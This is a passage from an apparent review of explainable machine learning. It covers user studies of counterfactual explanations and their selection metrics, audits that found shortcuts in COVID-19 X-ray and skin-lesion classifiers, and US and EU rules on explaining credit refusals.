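An explanation can raise people's satisfaction without improving their performance, or improve performance without raising satisfaction. Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions, the opposite of what they report for Wang and Yin. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), counterfactuals did well on both. People judged which features mattered to a system better with counterfactuals than with plain descriptions, and slightly better than with causal explanations. They were also more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but only slightly more than with descriptions.

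Developers usually choose among counterfactuals by computing metrics such as proximity, the size of the change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer the counterfactuals that score best. In a pilot study, 20 people considered 20 rejected loan applications and chose between two counterfactuals for each. The researchers compared two measures of distance, both with the form

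distance = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Ordinary proximity sets every weight wᵢ to 1. The weighted version used the researchers' own estimates of how hard each feature is to change.

In a pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, people chose the counterfactual with the better ordinary proximity in 63.81% of cases. This figure is a poor estimate of how often proximity matches preference in general, because the pilot used only pairs on which ordinary proximity and the researchers' weighted measure disagreed. People would probably have chosen the closer counterfactual more often in pairs where both measures favoured it. On the pairs tested, the researchers' weights matched people's preferences less well than equal weights did.

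Participants disagreed about which changes are hard. One would rather move from a private-sector job to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, while two others ranked a smaller loan as the easiest change. Sometimes participants chose a counterfactual only because the alternative required a change they considered unacceptable.

Choudhury and colleagues ran a two-day study with 41 people and developed a model with personal weights and a personal limit on how far each feature may change. It predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. To use it, a lender would first have to ask each applicant to make a series of comparisons. The choices in the study were about hypothetical loans, and people may not manage to do what they say they would.

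*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals explained predictions about whether mushrooms are poisonous, how overweight people are and whether patients have heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals on criteria such as whether they were understandable, plausible and satisfying.

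Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined ratings (r = 0.31). This metric measures how much closer a counterfactual is to examples of its new class than to examples of any other. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Combining metrics to predict the ratings also worked poorly, and including more than three or four usually made the predictions worse.

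In the mushroom dataset, measures of the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with satisfaction, while several correlations in the obesity dataset were positive. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper's average ratings also use lower numbers for better ratings. If the correlations do too, the preferences are the opposite of what the paper reports, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The main finding, that these metrics are a poor substitute for asking people, holds either way because the metrics don't track people's opinions consistently across datasets. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations.

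A metric that doesn't predict how people rate explanations may still predict how well they learn from them. Liedeker and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. A developer who chose counterfactuals by user ratings instead of proximity could therefore end up with explanations that teach people less, even though people prefer them.

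Domnich and colleagues used 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals to study which qualities make people satisfied with an explanation. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning that a person could make the change, and trust, which here meant believing that the change would bring about the desired outcome. The same people rated every quality, so a good overall impression may have raised all their scores.

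### Mistaking a counterfactual for a fact about the world

Even when a counterfactual is valid, people may be wrong to believe that making the change will bring about the desired outcome. For example, the DiCE counterfactual that included marriage flipped the income prediction, but marrying might not have raised the woman's income. An attribution that gave marital status a large value could be misread in the same way. The risk may be greater with counterfactuals because people commonly use "if this had been different" sentences to talk about causes.

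Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, found evidence of this error in two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, counterfactual explanations of a system's predictions made people more likely to see the features it used as causes in the real world. The explanations didn't justify this inference, since most such systems learn only which features occur together.

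People can also mistake the hypothetical changes in a counterfactual for real ones. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), eight US state judges thought aloud while deciding whether to release fictional defendants before trial. They saw the recommendation of a risk assessment tool that their courts already used, then counterfactuals showing how small changes to the defendant's record would alter the recommendation. At first, the judges thought the record had actually changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the counterfactuals, explaining that they had to decide about the actual defendant.

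The judges could have used the counterfactuals to see how sensitive the recommendation was to details such as one earlier conviction, but none did, even after the researchers explained how. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training explains this, because judges ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, not if the defendant had been a different person. The study included only eight judges, but they reacted very consistently.

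A warning can reduce the causal error. In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes, which weakened the effect of the counterfactuals on their beliefs. But a loan applicant who reads such a warning still doesn't know which of the suggested changes would help.

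## Use in medicine, lending and law

Outside experiments, most people who look at model explanations are the engineers who build the model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Most organisations used explanations internally for debugging and did not give them to the people affected by decisions. Attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and many were Shapley values.

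*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of about 120 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some method of explanation, most often feature importance (72%) or SHAP (64%). Many of these firms' models are ensembles of decision trees, which integrated gradients can't be applied to, so the figures are weak evidence of what people choose for neural networks. They also don't show whether anyone acted on the explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had seen methods such as LIME and SHAP give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and they usually resolved the conflict with rules of thumb or a favourite method.

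### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data to find out what they relied on. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408, taken from scientific publications and websites. The negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

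DeGrave and colleagues then made attribution maps with GradientSHAP, using X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. In the map for one patient with COVID-19, the brightest regions were the bottom corners.

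The maps located possible shortcuts but often didn't show what the network was responding to. A highlighted letter is fairly easy to interpret because the two collections used different styles of marker, but a highlighted edge could reflect the patient's position, the brightness of the border or the cropping of the picture.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to make X-rays from one collection look like those from the other. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, added or removed markers, and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so these images served as counterfactuals. But the generative model was trained on the two collections without using the classifiers. Its changes showed what a classifier could use to tell the collections apart, and some may not have affected these classifiers.

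Direct tests confirmed that the networks used both the markers and the position of the shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These effect sizes come from individual X-rays chosen as illustrations.

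Testing at a new hospital would not have found every shortcut. Networks could also learn to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and they still recognised both at other hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, a classifier can use it and still do well on the test.

The networks were replicas, so the audit is indirect evidence about the published ones. The shortcuts also depend on the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

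### What skin-lesion classifiers rely on

Many signs of skin cancer are colours or textures, which heatmaps show poorly. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, and the others were academic models or reproductions of them.

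In one study of a medical image classifier, initial attribution maps from GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM showed only that the classifier might be using the lesion, and the methods sometimes gave inconsistent results even on that point. KernelSHAP took about an hour per image.

They then trained two generative models for each classifier, one for ordinary photographs and one for images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Unlike the model in the COVID-19 audit, these models learned from the classifier's output. From a single image, each model produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant.

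DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the generator changed only features the classifier used by adding a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The classifier had not been trained on images with this dot. An earlier version of the technique added or removed the dot, which would have suggested that the classifier used it. Their revised version did neither. The earlier version rewarded images for resembling real examples of the target class, while the revised one rewarded them only for looking real. The generative model in the COVID-19 audit had the same weakness as the earlier version, so the marker swaps were important.

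Two dermatologists examined the results of five classifiers on 192 photographs, a total of 960 pairs of images. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. At first they described the differences in their own words, and later they chose from a list based on those answers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent about 24 hours on the whole set.

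Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually made a malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the lesion. Other differences were in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint. Some of these pushed one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant".

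DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The same lesion could therefore get a different result under different lighting. The researchers had no reliable way to edit most of the other features one at a time, so the evidence for those comes from the counterfactuals.

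Darker surrounding skin also made malignant predictions more likely. The cause could be skin colour, shadows or camera settings, and the generated images don't separate them. Any of these could harm patients with dark skin, but a developer would need to know which was responsible to correct the problem.

The audit gives good evidence that counterfactuals can reveal colour and texture that a heatmap can't display, but weaker evidence about how the two formats compare. DeGrave and colleagues displayed the attributions without their signs. They illustrate the maps' failure with three photographs and one classifier, whereas the counterfactuals received two days of expert review. They also kept only photographs for which the generator produced convincing images for all five classifiers. Finally, a dermatologist can name only patterns that a person can see.

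The counterfactuals were useful to dermatologists, which is consistent with the X-ray experiment in which people without medical training described a network's evidence better after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing heatmaps. Google researchers have adopted a similar procedure in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), combining generated images with review by experts from several fields.

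Case reports like these can't establish how often an explanation exposes a fault, partly because audits that find nothing are less likely to be published. Neither audit had a comparison team that examined the same classifiers without explanations, so a careful look at the data might have revealed some of the same shortcuts. The audits also didn't measure whether developers repaired their classifiers or whether patients received better diagnoses.

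### Reasons and advice for a refused applicant

A person refused a loan may want to know why the lender refused, or what would change the decision. Attributions are better suited to the first question and counterfactuals to the second, and the two answers can involve different features.

Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and lends to anyone with at least 60.

| | Income | Length of credit history | Unused credit on cards | Total |
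|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of applicants who just pass | 22 | 15 | 23 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 14 | 26 | 70 |

Because the score is a simple sum, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each factor an attribution equal to the applicant's points minus the average over the baselines. With people who just pass as the baselines, the attributions are −2, −10 and +2, so the main reason for refusal is the short credit history. With all applicants as the baselines, they are −10, −9 and −1, so the main reason is income. The official commentary on US lending rules allows both comparisons, so a lender can choose which of these reasons to give by choosing the baselines.

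A counterfactual explanation must identify a change that would earn the applicant ten more points. The applicant can't quickly lengthen a credit history, but could pay down card balances until that factor earned 35 points. Card balances are the one factor on which the applicant already does better than people who just pass. An applicant told only about the credit history might wait years unnecessarily. Advice only to pay down the cards would be usable, but it wouldn't show the applicant that a short history was the main difference from people who just pass.

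A neural network's attributions may not show whether to raise or lower a feature, and the counterfactual may no longer lead to approval if the lender retrains its model before the applicant has paid off their credit cards. An applicant would therefore benefit from receiving both, along with the date until which the lender will honour the counterfactual.

### What US lenders must tell applicants

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusals and other unfavourable decisions, known as adverse actions, but does not require them to give advice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the applicant a specific statement of the principal reasons. Under the rules reproduced by Justia (2024), it may instead tell the applicant how to obtain that statement.

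The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons or prescribe SHAP or any other method of finding them. The law firm Skadden (2024) notes that, according to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. That commentary has barely changed in over 20 years and doesn't discuss modern machine learning. It also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. For example, "length of credit history" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell how long a history the lender wants.

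However, the reasons a lender gives must be the ones it actually used. Lenders often use a sample form that lists common reasons. The law firm Covington (2023) points out that Regulation B has for decades barred lenders from ticking the closest reason on the list if it wasn't a factor in their decision. In a 2022 circular quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders must give accurate, specific reasons even if their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

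When a lender gives reasons for a refusal, accuracy means much the same as faithfulness. This is difficult for lenders that use neural networks, because SHAP and integrated gradients can produce different principal reasons for the same refusal. A lender can more easily defend its choice of reasons if it fixed the method and baseline in advance and checked the reasons by changing those features and rerunning the network.

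CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) cites the commentary's rule that a lender can't explain its own decision just by listing the key factors behind an applicant's credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also imposes a separate duty on anyone who takes an adverse action because of a consumer report, including landlords, employers and insurers. If such a report contributes to a refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) notes.

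Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau withdrew a 2020 advisory on lending programmes for underserved communities after a rollback of other parts of the fair-lending rules. The advisory did not cover notices of refusal. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so withdrawing guidance doesn't remove it.

States are adding their own rules. In early December 2026, PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reported that Colorado had adopted rules covering automated decisions about existing loans as well as new ones. The rules also specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review of a decision.

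### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring counterfactual explanations. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

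Dun & Bradstreet answered that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It sent her information that included a score suggesting very good credit. The Austrian court found clear signs that this information was wrong, since the assessment actually used had led to her refusal. An explanation that implies the opposite of the actual decision is very unfaithful.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, and the complexity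 of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

For credit profiling of this kind, the Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed much the same in 2017. A list of attributions alone fits this description less well. The Court didn't require companies to use this form of explanation, and it didn't say whether one counterfactual is enough or whether the suggested change has to be one the person could make.

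CK could not query the system, so she could not check a counterfactual or an attribution. An interested party can manipulate perturbation-based, gradient-based and counterfactual explanations. The judgment partly remedies secrecy by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with EU law. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services about the judgment.

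Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a person makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 doesn't mention attributions or counterfactuals.

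The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. If Article 86 applies before that definition does, lenders can argue that the right it grants has no practical effect until the definition applies. An applicant refused by a fully automated system in late 2026 therefore has a firmer claim under the GDPR than under Article 86.
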